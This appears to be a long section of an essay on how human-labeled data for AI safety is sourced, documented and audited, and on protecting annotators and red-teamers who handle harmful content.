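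The lack of an "unsure" option probably affected a much smaller share of snippets in the main test set, but those snippets mattered more. The classifiers missed four snippets, and a labeler could reasonably have marked at least two of them "unsure".

Redwood could have cheaply recovered part of the lost information by rechecking the snippets labeled as injuries and those on which the first two labelers disagreed, fewer than 3,000 in all. This would have found most of the doubtful snippets but missed those that both labelers had reluctantly called harmless. Keeping the "unsure" label in the adversarial tests would also have helped, since researchers can report results both with doubtful cases counted as injuries and with them left out.

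A researcher could have caught the mistake by labeling 20 snippets in the vendor's interface before the work began. Redwood deserves some credit for publishing the mistake, since readers could not have known about it otherwise.

### Meta's investment in Scale AI

A vendor that serves several AI developers learns what each of them is working on. Its staff see the prompts and guidelines, and often the answers of unreleased models. Clients have to trust that none of this reaches a competitor.

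In 2025, Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI, and Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang left to join Meta. According to Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs*, several longtime customers, including rivals of Meta, then stopped working with Scale. The article doesn't name them or report that Scale passed any client's data to Meta. The rivals had reason to leave even if Scale protected their data, because a competitor now partly owned their supplier and they couldn't check what Meta could see.

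About a month after the deal, Scale reportedly laid off 14% of its workforce. In 2026 it cut more jobs in the team that supplies data to major AI developers. Scale confirmed these cuts, and Business Insider's source put the number at dozens. A spokesperson said the company was still investing in that business. Scale has also turned toward custom AI systems for large companies and government agencies.

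Even if a small safety team doesn't care whether Meta can see its guidelines, the vendor's layoffs matter to it because the manager who spent two months learning its definition of harm may be among the people who leave. The replacement will have the written guidelines but not the answers to workers' questions, so the next batch of labels could differ from the last even though the rules are the same.

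### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the code was designed to steal login credentials. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts dated June 25, confirms that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded data, including experts' personal information. The letter doesn't mention clients' data. Mercor had emailed people in early April about an incident, but it sent the letter nearly three months after the intruder lost access.

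The amount of data stolen is less certain. Lapsus$, a hacking group that extorts companies, claimed to have up to four terabytes. The Next Web (2026) gave a breakdown based on court filings and the hackers' claims: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database of users, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. It said the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people may have been exposed. It also said Mercor had found the four-terabyte figure, but Nolan attributed it to Lapsus$, and Mercor's letter gives no total.

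Reports that the hackers took clients' training data are unconfirmed, according to Nolan. A sample that Lapsus$ published appeared to contain Slack messages and internal support tickets. Futurism, a technology news site, concluded that the theft "very likely" exposed clients' sensitive information. That is a reasonable guess, since contractors discuss their projects on Slack.

A Meta spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had paused its work with Mercor after the data breach and was investigating, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI continued its Mercor projects while it checked whether its own datasets were exposed, and said the breach did not affect its users' data, according to Benzinga.

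PYMNTS also reports at least seven class-action lawsuits over the breach. Besides claims about contractors' privacy, the plaintiffs allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. If the allegation about training material were true, a client could be using another company's confidential work without knowing it.

Leaked safety data can cause problems that most other leaked data doesn't. If a held-out test gets out, developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident, and their models will then look safer than they are. A collection of successful attacks is directly useful to anyone who wants to attack the same model. Leaked guidelines would show where the line is between allowed and forbidden answers.

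### Contract terms for safety data

A contract can't prevent every failure, but it can give the research team the information to notice one. Seven terms matter most.

- Named workers: the vendor should attach a stable ID to every label and announce when people join or leave. Researchers need this to find a careless annotator, to see whether five people did most of the work, and to have the same people judge two versions of a model. They should also ask whether anyone labeling the test helped write the training data. IDs are better than real names, because a thief can do less with them.
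- Raw labels: the team should get every answer from every worker, with the time it was given, so that it can study disagreements and changes over time.
- Guideline versions: each label should record which version of the rules and of the interface the worker saw, and only the research team should be able to approve a change. Redwood's missing option is a reason to include the answer buttons as well as the text.
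- Right to audit: researchers should be able to relabel a sample, use the same screen as the workers and speak to some of them without a manager present. Otherwise the only evidence about the vendor's quality comes from the vendor.
- Confidentiality: the vendor should not reuse one client's prompts, guidelines or attacks for another. The contract should still let the research team publish its methods and its mistakes, and let workers report dangerous or abusive material.
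- Deletion: the vendor should delete its copies by a fixed date and confirm this in writing, including backups and copies held by subcontractors. Hackers can't steal files that no longer exist.
- Several suppliers: the team should stay free to use more than one, so that a breach or a sale doesn't stop the whole project. It should check who owns them, because different names can hide one company. Bianet notes that Scale operates Outlier and Remotasks, and that DataAnnotation belongs to Surge AI.

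A small client may not have the bargaining power to get all seven. Raw labels and guideline versions should be the easiest to ask for, because they cost a vendor little and let researchers investigate most problems afterwards.

Using two vendors can also make the labels inconsistent, because their workers may apply the rules differently. The team can measure this by giving both vendors the same items. Suppose each labels the same 500 answers, and the first marks 60 harmful and the second 40, with 20 in common. Then the first vendor alone flagged 40 answers, and the second alone flagged 20. If the vendors were equally strict, a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about 1% of the time, so the team should find out which rules they interpret differently before combining their labels.

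### A benchmark from several vendors

MLCommons built AILuminate, a test of how often AI systems give hazardous answers, with prompts from three main suppliers. It asked six of more than 25 candidates for full proposals and interviewed those six. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals on the organization and its communication, the proposal itself, past work, method and cost. A seventh member managed the process but gave no scores. MLCommons chose the three suppliers after a second interview and gave several other organizations pilot projects.

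The suppliers wrote roughly equal numbers of prompts, spread evenly over 12 hazard categories and two kinds of user, naive ones and those who know a few tricks for misleading a chatbot. Because each supplier covered all of these, MLCommons could compare suppliers without mistaking a difference in subject for a difference in style.

The even split also limits the damage one weak supplier can do, but doesn't eliminate it. The official test has 12,000 prompts, and a system earns the top grade only if at most 0.1% of its answers violate the rules. A system that fails on 0.12% of well-written prompts should therefore miss the top grade. But if one supplier's 4,000 prompts were too weak to provoke any failures, the system would fail about 10 times on the other 8,000, which is 0.08% of the whole test, and would get the top grade.

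MLCommons required the suppliers to write new prompts and to state whether a language model had generated or translated any part of each one. If they produced variations on a template, they had to hand over the template. MLCommons owns the prompts and can publish them. These terms address two of the problems described above, material that belongs to someone else and prompt counts inflated by copying.

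Fifteen volunteers then checked whether the prompts were realistic. Each read 30 to 50, for a total of 450 to 750 across four languages. If they divided these evenly among the three suppliers and four languages, they read 38 to 63 prompts for each combination. They would then have a 28% to 46% chance of missing a fault that affected 2% of one supplier's Hindi prompts. The checks were enough to catch a supplier whose work was generally poor, and MLCommons found all three generally satisfactory.

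For Hindi, MLCommons also chose Tattle Civic Tech, an organization in India, to write 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes with the help of social workers, psychologists and journalists. Its main suppliers could use machine translation and had only a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture.

MLCommons keeps the official test prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. It drew the official and practice sets at random from the same pool, so a supplier can't tell from its own files which prompts are in the official test. But each supplier still has about a third of the pool, and a thief who copied all three suppliers' files would have nearly all of it.

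Two other companies supplied people to label answers, with three raters for each answer. The labels helped train the automatic judge that grades the systems. They covered answers to the practice prompts, so the annotation companies didn't need to see the official test. MLCommons considers the judge's errors the largest source of uncertainty it has observed in the grades. Its list of improvements includes clearer guidelines and more frequent meetings with the annotators, even though it had hired companies to manage them.

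## What outsiders can check about the data

A research team can audit its vendor, but people who rely on its results later have only what the team publishes. Suppose a paper reports that 12% of a chatbot's answers were harmful. If the paper includes documentation of the work, a reader can find out who the annotators were, what rules they had and how the team settled disagreements. If the team also publishes the labels, she can do a re-analysis, recomputing the 12% and checking whether one strict annotator accounts for most of it. If she has the answers and the guidelines, she can attempt a replication by hiring new annotators and seeing whether they also mark about 12% harmful.

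A result may not hold with other annotators even if it is well documented. Published labels can also be hard to interpret without documentation, as in HH-RLHF, whose labels mix the workers' own views with the researchers' advice.

Belz, Shimorina and colleagues found in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) that the field was far from agreeing on what reproducibility means. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a scheme by Cohen and colleagues that separates the ability to repeat an experiment's steps from the ability to get the same result. When an experiment relies on human labels, researchers often can't even repeat the steps.

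### What papers report

*Who Annotates in NLP?* measured the documentation of annotation tasks across six publication venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). A search of titles and abstracts from 2018 to 2025 for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation", returned 1,995 papers. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read each paper and filled in a 26-field form for every annotation task. It found 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers.

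| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reports it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Most papers describe the size of the job and the kind of people who did it. Readers usually can't see the rules these workers applied or tell whether they were trained to use them.

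Researchers left out details of recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often when they paid people to evaluate a model than when they built a dataset, and the gap lasted throughout the period. This matters for safety because a claim that one model is less harmful than another usually depends on an evaluation.

In 2022, ACL venues introduced a checklist that asks authors about annotation and ethics. The audit scored each task by the share of relevant details its paper reported. The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, took a small step up in 2022 and then rose more slowly. Model evaluations became much more common after 2022, but that can't fully explain the slowdown, because scores leveled off for dataset papers too. The researchers suggest that the checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading, perhaps because of a similar checklist at another conference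 in 2021. They had no comparison group, so they can't say what would have happened without the ACL checklist.

To test the model's reading, the researchers labeled 72 tasks from 41 papers by hand and settled their disagreements. The model matched these labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people had matched each other (79.2%), so roughly one extracted value in five may be wrong or debatable. Agreement was lower for fields that need interpretation, including recruitment and the availability of guidelines, so the 90.4% and 34.1% are less precise than they look. The researchers had started with 61 papers but dropped 20, some because they couldn't agree on how many tasks a paper contained, and the model probably does worse on papers like those.

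The audit doesn't cover safety data specifically. Reporting in its closest category, which includes hate speech and bias, was not systematically better than in the rest. Papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract may document it better than others, so the true reporting rates could be lower. A project may also have trained its annotators even if its paper doesn't mention training.

A second audit had people read the papers. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer pieces of generated text, including 26 on safety and jailbreaking. They looked for 20 details and counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16, but the median paper reported seven. Only 29% mentioned payment and 11% ethics review.

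Mei and colleagues also found that 65% of papers named no recruitment platform. This can be consistent with the first audit's 90.4%, because a paper that says "we recruited graduate students" describes recruitment without naming a platform, and the two audits covered different kinds of papers.

### Attempts to repeat human evaluations

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, looked for published evaluations that several laboratories could repeat. They began with 177 papers and excluded 61, including any whose evaluation needed specialists such as doctors or would cost more than $2,000 in evaluator payments. They judged that fewer than 5% of the other 116 gave enough public information to repeat the work.

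The team emailed the researchers who wrote the 116 papers. Only 45 replied, and 20 of them sent enough material to continue. After more rounds of questions, the team had complete information for experiments from 15 papers. Authors who didn't help most often said that they had left their position, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. Some company researchers couldn't share information for business reasons.

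The team chose six experiments and found flaws in five. One paper's figures made systems look better or worse than they were. In another case, the researchers tried to put items in random order but did it incorrectly. Better documentation might not have exposed this mistake, because they believed the order was random. Researchers on another project barred people who failed an attention check from further work but kept the answers they had already given. Some annotators described as experts were graduate students or colleagues.

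The project then changed its plan, correcting and standardizing experiments where necessary and having two laboratories repeat each one. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 sets of ratings with at least one completed rerun. By the project's rough scale for how much scores vary between runs, eight or nine sets were close to the original and four or five were far from it.

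One of the worst results came from rerunning a task in which two people checked scientific definitions for factual errors. In the original study, both people found errors in 16% of one system's definitions, 33% of another's and 67% of a third's. Two new evaluators found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%, so the system that ranked best in the original ranked worst in the rerun. In another experiment, seven people picked the best and worst of four summaries, and seven new people produced almost identical scores.

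Experiments with seven or more evaluators usually gave closer results. Those in which people compared outputs also did somewhat better on average than those in which people scored each output separately. This is mildly encouraging for preference labels, though the experiments differed in other ways too. None of the 26 sets measured how harmful a chatbot's answers were, and the nearest measured social acceptability. Every original author had also cooperated, so evaluations whose authors lost the files or never replied might do worse.

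### Anthropic's 2022 release

Anthropic published its red-teaming attacks with a datasheet, a set of answers to standard questions about a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). In Anthropic's datasheet, Ganguli and colleagues recorded when they collected the data (November 2021 to June 2022), what they paid workers, what they told them about publication and what they removed. They also reported that the ethics review was informal and internal, which a critic could reasonably object to.

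Each released attack includes the conversation, the worker's plan and success rating, the type and size of the model, and an arbitrary worker ID. Anyone can use the IDs to check how much of the data came from the busiest workers. Other researchers have used the release to compare the attacks with STAR's, and Chehbouni and colleagues used Anthropic's related harmlessness comparisons in their audit.

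The datasheet lists topic tags but not success ratings for the 1,000 conversations that reviewers read, so outsiders can't recompute the published agreement scores. Worker IDs in the release run from 0 to 318, which allows for 319 workers, but the paper reports 324. The team deleted every conversation that its filter for personal information flagged, which may have removed all the conversations from a few workers.

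Ganguli and colleagues listed arguments for and against releasing the data before they did so. Others could use it to build safety classifiers and study attacks, and few teams could afford to collect it themselves. The workers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. But people could also use the data to train a harmful model, find weaknesses in deployed systems or pick out ugly examples to embarrass the company. The researchers consulted academics and representatives of three companies, who generally favored release, but the researchers regretted that they had made the decision "in a vacuum."

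Anthropic's recent documents are much less specific about its human data. The Claude Opus 4.8 system card's passage on crowd workers, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, lists three kinds of task but gives no headcount, pay rate or guidelines. The Next Web took a headcount from Anthropic's Risk Report, but it covers everyone with access to Anthropic's feedback platforms, so readers can't tell from it how many people judged the answers behind a particular safety score.

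The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2022 paper was about red-teaming methods and a system card covers a whole product. But readers have more reason to want the details in a system card, because it supports claims about a model the public uses rather than research models like those in the 2022 paper.

### Reasons to withhold data

Dangerous content is a good reason to withhold some text, such as weapons instructions, working attacks and secret test questions, but not to withhold the labels. A table with entries such as "annotator 17 marked answer 4,052 unsafe" wouldn't help an attacker, but it would let outsiders recompute how often annotators agreed and see which annotators did most of the labeling. To judge whether a label was right, an independent reviewer would have to read the answer under supervision.

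The fear that someone will use a safety dataset to train a harmful model is a weaker reason to withhold the data. Ganguli and colleagues cite GPT-4chan, which an independent developer trained in 2022 without a safety dataset, using posts from a notoriously racist message board.

Trade secrets can justify withholding most of a large preference dataset, because a competitor could train on labels that cost millions of dollars. But a company can't justify withholding every label on those grounds, since outsiders need a random sample of only about 1,000 to estimate the error rate. An outsider should choose the sample, because a company could easily leave out embarrassing labels. Some annotation guidelines may reveal unreleased product plans, but the annotators' pay and training, their number and their agreement rates reveal very little that a competitor could use.

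Privacy is a good reason to remove workers' names and personal details from a dataset, but not their labels, which can be listed under arbitrary IDs. Information about workers' backgrounds needs more care because it can identify them. Only two of the 115 people in Anthropic's survey were 65 or older, and a colleague might have recognized one of them if the company had published their ages alongside their conversations. Anthropic collected the survey anonymously and published only totals, which protected respondents but kept the researchers from testing whether people's backgrounds affected their attacks. A team that needs such a test can publish results for broad groups and keep individual records private.

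Vendor confidentiality is the weakest of the four reasons. A vendor's contract may forbid the client from publishing rates or guidelines, but the client agreed to those terms and can ask for different ones next time. If the vendor handles pay, the research team may not know the hourly rate, in which case it should say so. A vendor may be justified in keeping its recruiting methods private, but that doesn't justify the client hiding how many people labeled each answer.

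Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge another motive for withholding red-teaming data: it can embarrass the organization that publishes it. This motive explains a lot of secrecy but does not justify it.

### A minimum disclosure list

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), by Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, extends datasheets to include the people who label the data. Its questions cover how a team chose its annotators and platform, what it paid, and how it turned individual answers into final labels. The following list combines these questions with the recommendations in *Who Annotates in NLP?* and the questions in datasheets. Mei and colleagues addressed much of this list in one paragraph about their own annotation.

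- Purpose: which training step or published result depends on these labels.
- People: how many annotators took part, how the team recruited them, their expertise and languages, and what share of the work the busiest ones did. For judgments of harm, the team should add a summary of their backgrounds.
- Rules: the guidelines, the answer options, any training, and the dates of any changes. If a rule is too sensitive to publish, the team should describe its subject.
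- Conditions: typical hourly pay, what annotators agreed to, and who reviewed the ethics of the project.
- Checks: the number of labels per item, agreement before any discussion, how the team settled disagreements, and what it discarded.
- Models: the name, version and prompt of any model that labeled items or suggested labels.
- Labels: every annotator's answer under an arbitrary ID, or a random sample that an outsider chose.
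- Omissions: what the team withheld and why, with a date for reconsidering if the danger is temporary.
- Upkeep: where the files are, who answers questions, and how users learn about corrections. Anthropic's datasheet says that the company hosts its 2022 data but doesn't maintain it, which at least tells users not to expect fixes.

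## Protecting workers who write and read harmful content

Annotators may spend a morning reading or writing threats and descriptions of child abuse. Disclosing their pay and who reviewed the project's ethics informs outsiders but doesn't protect the annotators. Researchers have surveyed several hundred people who read such material for a living, but they know much less about people who write it and very little about people who play an abuser for hours at a time.

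### Reading, writing and playing the abuser

Suppose a team wants a chatbot that won't help a man control his wife. An annotator reads a finished conversation in which he threatens her, and marks the chatbot's answer harmful. A contractor writes a new threat, worded to get past a classifier. A red-teamer plays the husband for 16 turns, the average length of a conversation in STAR. He asks how to find out where his wife goes, makes excuses when the chatbot refuses, and succeeds if the chatbot helps.

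Most of the evidence on the effects of reading harmful content comes from content moderators, who decide whether posts on social media and other platforms break the rules. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company in the entertainment industry. On a questionnaire about the past week, 24% scored in the moderate-to-severe range for psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. In a survey of British students, 17% scored in the moderate-to-severe range.

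Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which people can develop from exposure to other people's suffering. Moderators who saw distressing content weekly or monthly had almost the same distress scores as those who saw it less often.

The survey can't show that exposure caused the distress. Spence and DeMarco asked how often moderators encountered content they found distressing, and someone who is already anxious may find more content distressing.

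In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 moderators over time at TaskUs, the outsourcing company where the researchers work. The moderators' average secondary trauma score stayed near 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, which counts as low, and burnout rose by about one point. But all the moderators had access to the company's resilience training, so there was no comparison group. TaskUs had also screened them before hiring them.

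Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed a third survey. The published averages imply that the other 180 were already doing worse at the second survey. Their secondary trauma scores averaged about 22.3, against 20.4 for those who completed the third, and their burnout scores about 19.4, against 17.7. Some of the 180 hadn't worked there long enough for a third survey. But if the most strained moderators were leaving, the average among those who stayed could look stable even while the job was harming people.

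Annotators who judge chatbot answers mostly read text, which may be milder than what moderators see. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper that compares red-teaming with other distressing jobs, cite moderators who found videos much worse with the sound on. Neither of the moderator surveys separated text from images and video. (Pendse and colleagues also give 93.1% as the share of moderators with moderate to severe distress in an earlier survey. Spence and DeMarco, who worked on what appears to be the same survey, put it at 34.6%.)

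*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from moderating content. A single case does not show how often this happens.

There is almost no evidence on the effects of writing harmful content as distinct from reading it. Writers decide what comes next, so the content doesn't surprise them and they can stop before it becomes more than they can bear. But they also have to invent it. Pendse and colleagues describe red-teamers who worried that their skill revealed a sinister imagination.

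Playing the abuser adds something else, because the worker takes part in the harmful exchange. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor". Their argument that it carries its own risks relies mainly on comparisons with other activities:

- American veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen.
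- Actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms in daily life.
- In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. They showed signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when they communicated with her only by text.

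The research on veterans is the best evidence that doing harm can be worse than seeing it, but killing a person is very different from typing messages to a chatbot. The virtual-reality experiment is much closer to red-teaming, but stress during an experiment doesn't show that people will be worse off a month later.

The main direct evidence comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems. According to Pendse and colleagues, the red-teamers reported disturbed sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame about doing or witnessing something that violates one's own values. But only nine of the 67 people surveyed and seven of the 22 interviewed did any red-teaming. Six of those seven also labeled data, and three of the six moderated content too, so it is hard to tell which job caused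 their symptoms. Nearly all the survey's respondents worked full-time, so the study provides little evidence about crowdworkers.

*AURA* and *When Testing AI Tests Us* share an author, Jina Suh of Microsoft Research, so they aren't fully independent. A third paper, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), acknowledges that there is "little empirical research about the psychological impact" of the work. Until a study follows red-teamers over time, the moderator surveys are the best guide to the risk, and they may understate it for people who spend their days role-playing.

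### Anthropic's safeguards and survey

Before Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who had worked to protect moderators at large technology companies, then followed much of their advice. Some protections depended on the task.

| | People who wrote attacks | People who reviewed finished attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about the content | Yes | Yes |
| Control over the content | Chose their own topics | Saw a preview and could skip |
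| Pay | By the set of five conversations on Mechanical Turk, by the hour on Upwork | At least $20 an hour |
| Contact with staff and each other | No shared channel described for Mechanical Turk workers | Shared Slack channel with daily messages |
| Published well-being survey | None | Optional, 49 responses |

Ganguli and colleagues thought reviewing was riskier than writing attacks, because reviewers read conversations they hadn't chosen. They assigned reviewing only to Upwork workers, whom they knew better. If Pendse and colleagues are right that playing the abuser can be harmful, the 307 Mechanical Turk workers who wrote attacks may have needed support just as much as the reviewers did.

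In the survey, reviewers rated how strongly the tasks they had just completed made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The averages were 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 each for "ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid", and 0.16 for "hostile". "Attentive" had the highest average, 1.73. Several reviewers also said they enjoyed the work.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a pool of only 15 people. Researchers sent the survey by hand over Slack, and the replies were sporadic. A reviewer who felt bad could ignore it or leave. The replies were also anonymous, so many of them may have come from a few cheerful reviewers. An average can also hide a serious problem. An average of 0.31 for "upset" could come from 15 replies of 1 and 34 of 0, or from three replies of 4, one of 3 and 45 of 0.

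Ganguli and colleagues say, based on surveys and informal feedback, that attack writers reported no significant negative emotions, but their published table of feelings covers only the reviewers.

The 50 or so busiest attack writers also worked few hours. At six minutes or less per attack, they averaged at most about 60 hours over the eight months of data collection, or less than two hours a week. A full-time red-teamer reaches 60 hours in under two weeks, so Anthropic's experience is a poor guide to how that person will feel after a year.

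### Which safeguards work

Ganguli and colleagues did not test their safeguards separately, so their survey can't show whether the warnings, the Slack channel or the short hours kept reviewers in a good mood. Research on moderators supports a few of these measures.

Warnings let people turn down the work before seeing any of it, but they protect only those who can afford to refuse. Neither Ganguli and colleagues nor Spence and DeMarco measured whether warnings reduce distress. TaskUs goes further by discussing the job with candidates and using a psychological test to screen out people it considers at risk. Screening may prevent some harm, but a test that excludes people with a history of abuse could remove the people who would recognize abuse fastest.

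Letting attack writers choose their topics protects them but can leave gaps in the data. Someone whose brother killed himself can avoid writing about suicide, but so can everyone else, and self-harm was among the less common topics in Anthropic's dataset. Limits on exposure left a similar gap in Sparrow's data on sexual aggression. A team could instead ask workers beforehand which subjects they refuse to handle, then assign the remaining subjects at random.

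Previews let reviewers skip some of the worst text, but skipping can distort the results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are severely harmful, and reviewers skip 30% of those and 2% of the rest. They will label 70 severe conversations and 882 others, so the severe share will appear to be 7.4% instead of 10%. A team can avoid this by recording every skip and offering the conversation to another reviewer who is willing to read it. The team can also use these records to learn which subjects reviewers find hardest. Ganguli and colleagues don't report how often their reviewers skipped.

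For images, blurring is better studied. Savio and colleagues cite experiments in which blurring or filters reduced moderators' negative feelings without slowing them down. Blurred text can't be read, but software can hide a passage until the reader clicks on it. Breaks with pleasant pictures are less promising, since experienced moderators in another study they cite reported more stress after looking at cute or awe-inspiring images between tasks.

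Limits on hours have some indirect support, since daily exposure was associated with more distress in Spence and DeMarco's survey. That suggests rotating harmful work so that each person does it one or two days a week, but it doesn't show how many hours a day are safe. Ganguli and colleagues encouraged workers to take breaks, set their own limits and alternate with milder tasks. But workers paid by the task lose money when they take a break, about $2.83 for ten minutes at $17 an hour. TaskUs paid moderators to attend wellness sessions during their shifts, and attendance was 80% to 90%. Paying for a half-hour break after every four hours of harmful work raises a team's wage bill for that work by an eighth.

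Contact with coworkers seems to help moderators. Pendse and colleagues cite a study in which moderators who talked to coworkers had less distress, while those who used mental health services did not. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used counseling had less secondary trauma but about as much distress as those who didn't. Such comparisons can hide a benefit of counseling, because people in distress have more reason to see a counselor.

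Some moderators also distrust the counselors. About 31% of those in Spence and DeMarco's survey had at least some concern about confidentiality, and they were considerably more distressed than the others. Moderators in other research feared that a counselor would report them to their employer, or that hearing about the work would traumatize the counselor. An outside service that shares nothing with the client or the vendor should ease the fear of being reported. Red-teamers face an extra obstacle because their contracts usually forbid them to discuss the weaknesses they find. A team can state in writing that red-teamers may still talk about how the work makes them feel.

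For people who play abusers, Pendse and colleagues suggest de-roling, which actors use to separate themselves from a character after a performance. A red-teamer might use a different username and chat program for attacks, and afterwards talk with colleagues about how it felt when an attack succeeded. Pendse and colleagues have not tested this on red-teamers. De-roling costs little, but somebody has to organize it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* points out that volunteers and crowdworkers get only the support that organizers choose to provide.

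### Pay, status and monitoring

Anthropic's project looks generous compared with the work that Kenyan labelers did for OpenAI at about the same time. OpenAI bought the labels from Sama, an outsourcing company, to build a tool that detects toxic text. TIME reported in January 2023 that Sama's labelers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Workers told TIME they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. All four workers it interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and that counseling sessions were rare and unhelpful because of pressure to be productive.

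Sama disputed much of this. It said that the target was 70 passages a shift, that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that they could see licensed therapists individually as well as in groups. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

The two accounts describe very different jobs, because a target of 250 passages leaves about two minutes for each, and a target of 70 leaves nearly eight. Records of how long each label took would help show which account is right, which is another reason for clients to ask vendors for them. The accounts are closer on pay. Even Sama's highest figure is less than a fifth of the $20 an hour that Anthropic paid its reviewers, although living costs in Kenya are much lower than in the United States. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, according to TIME, but Sama said that this also had to cover supervisors and other costs,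 so a client can't assume that paying a vendor well means the workers are paid well.

Workers have also sued Scale AI, a data-labeling vendor. In late 2024 and early 2025, they filed several lawsuits in California alleging that the company had wrongly treated them as independent contractors. In one case, workers alleged that writing prompts about violence and abuse had harmed them psychologically. Scale said it would defend itself, and that it warned workers about sensitive content and let them opt out at any time.

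These are claims and replies, but Spence and DeMarco also mention a court finding. A Spanish court ruled that a moderator's mental health condition was due to his or her work. They also mention that Meta settled a case in which moderators accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury, though the settlement did not establish that the accusation was true.

Employment status often determines who pays for treatment. Pendse and colleagues cite an interview with a content moderator who had to ask the company's full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist. In the United States, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that only 23% of 160 data workers had health insurance through their employer.

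The median worker in the survey earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. About a quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for it. Someone who earns the median wage for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid makes about $11.75 an hour.

Working conditions can also affect the labels. In the survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately. Because a union and an advocacy group ran the survey, dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to answer, and employers might describe the training differently. A research team could check for these problems by asking its own annotators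 the same questions anonymously.

The newest dispute concerns worker monitoring. In October 2026, Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* reported that noyb, a European digital rights group, was filing complaints about how Scale AI's Outlier platform tracks its 900,000 workers. Scale has denied the accusations.

Keystroke records can help research teams catch annotators who paste in answers from a chatbot. But they also record how a person works, and a log of a red-teamer's attacks includes every slur she typed on the job. If hackers copied such a log, as they copied contractors' personal information from Mercor, they could publish her attacks under her name. A team can help protect workers by telling them what it collects, storing names separately from transcripts, and deleting keystroke records once it has checked the work.

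### Whether annotators are research subjects

Universities have a system for protecting people in research, and annotators may or may not qualify for it. In the United States, the regulations known as the Common Rule require an institutional review board (IRB) to check research on "human subjects". The argument that annotators are human subjects has four premises:

1. Building a safety dataset, or testing a model with it, is research if the aim is to produce generalizable knowledge.
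2. Researchers interact with annotators, because the rule counts communication as interaction.
3. Researchers obtain information through this interaction and use it in the research.
4. Anyone from whom researchers obtain and use information in this way is a human subject.

Shmueli and colleagues looked for ethics review in 703 crowdsourcing papers published at leading language technology venues from 2015 to 2020. Only 14 of the papers mentioned IRB review or an exemption from it. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, attribute to them the broad conclusion that an IRB should look at every annotation project that counts as research.

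Kaushik and colleagues reject the fourth premise. The rule defines a human subject as a person "about whom" a researcher obtains information, and a label comes from the annotator but is usually about the text. To support this reading, they argue that nobody thinks a researcher is experimenting on herself when she labels 100 chatbot answers, and that the same work should have the same status when a crowdworker labels the next 100.

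The symmetry between researchers and crowdworkers doesn't settle whether crowdworkers are research subjects, because both could be. Kaushik and colleagues reply that the members of every research team, including the staff of a medical trial, would then be subjects, since colleagues constantly give each other information that the research uses. They consider this absurd and conclude that such crowdworkers are an extension of the research staff.

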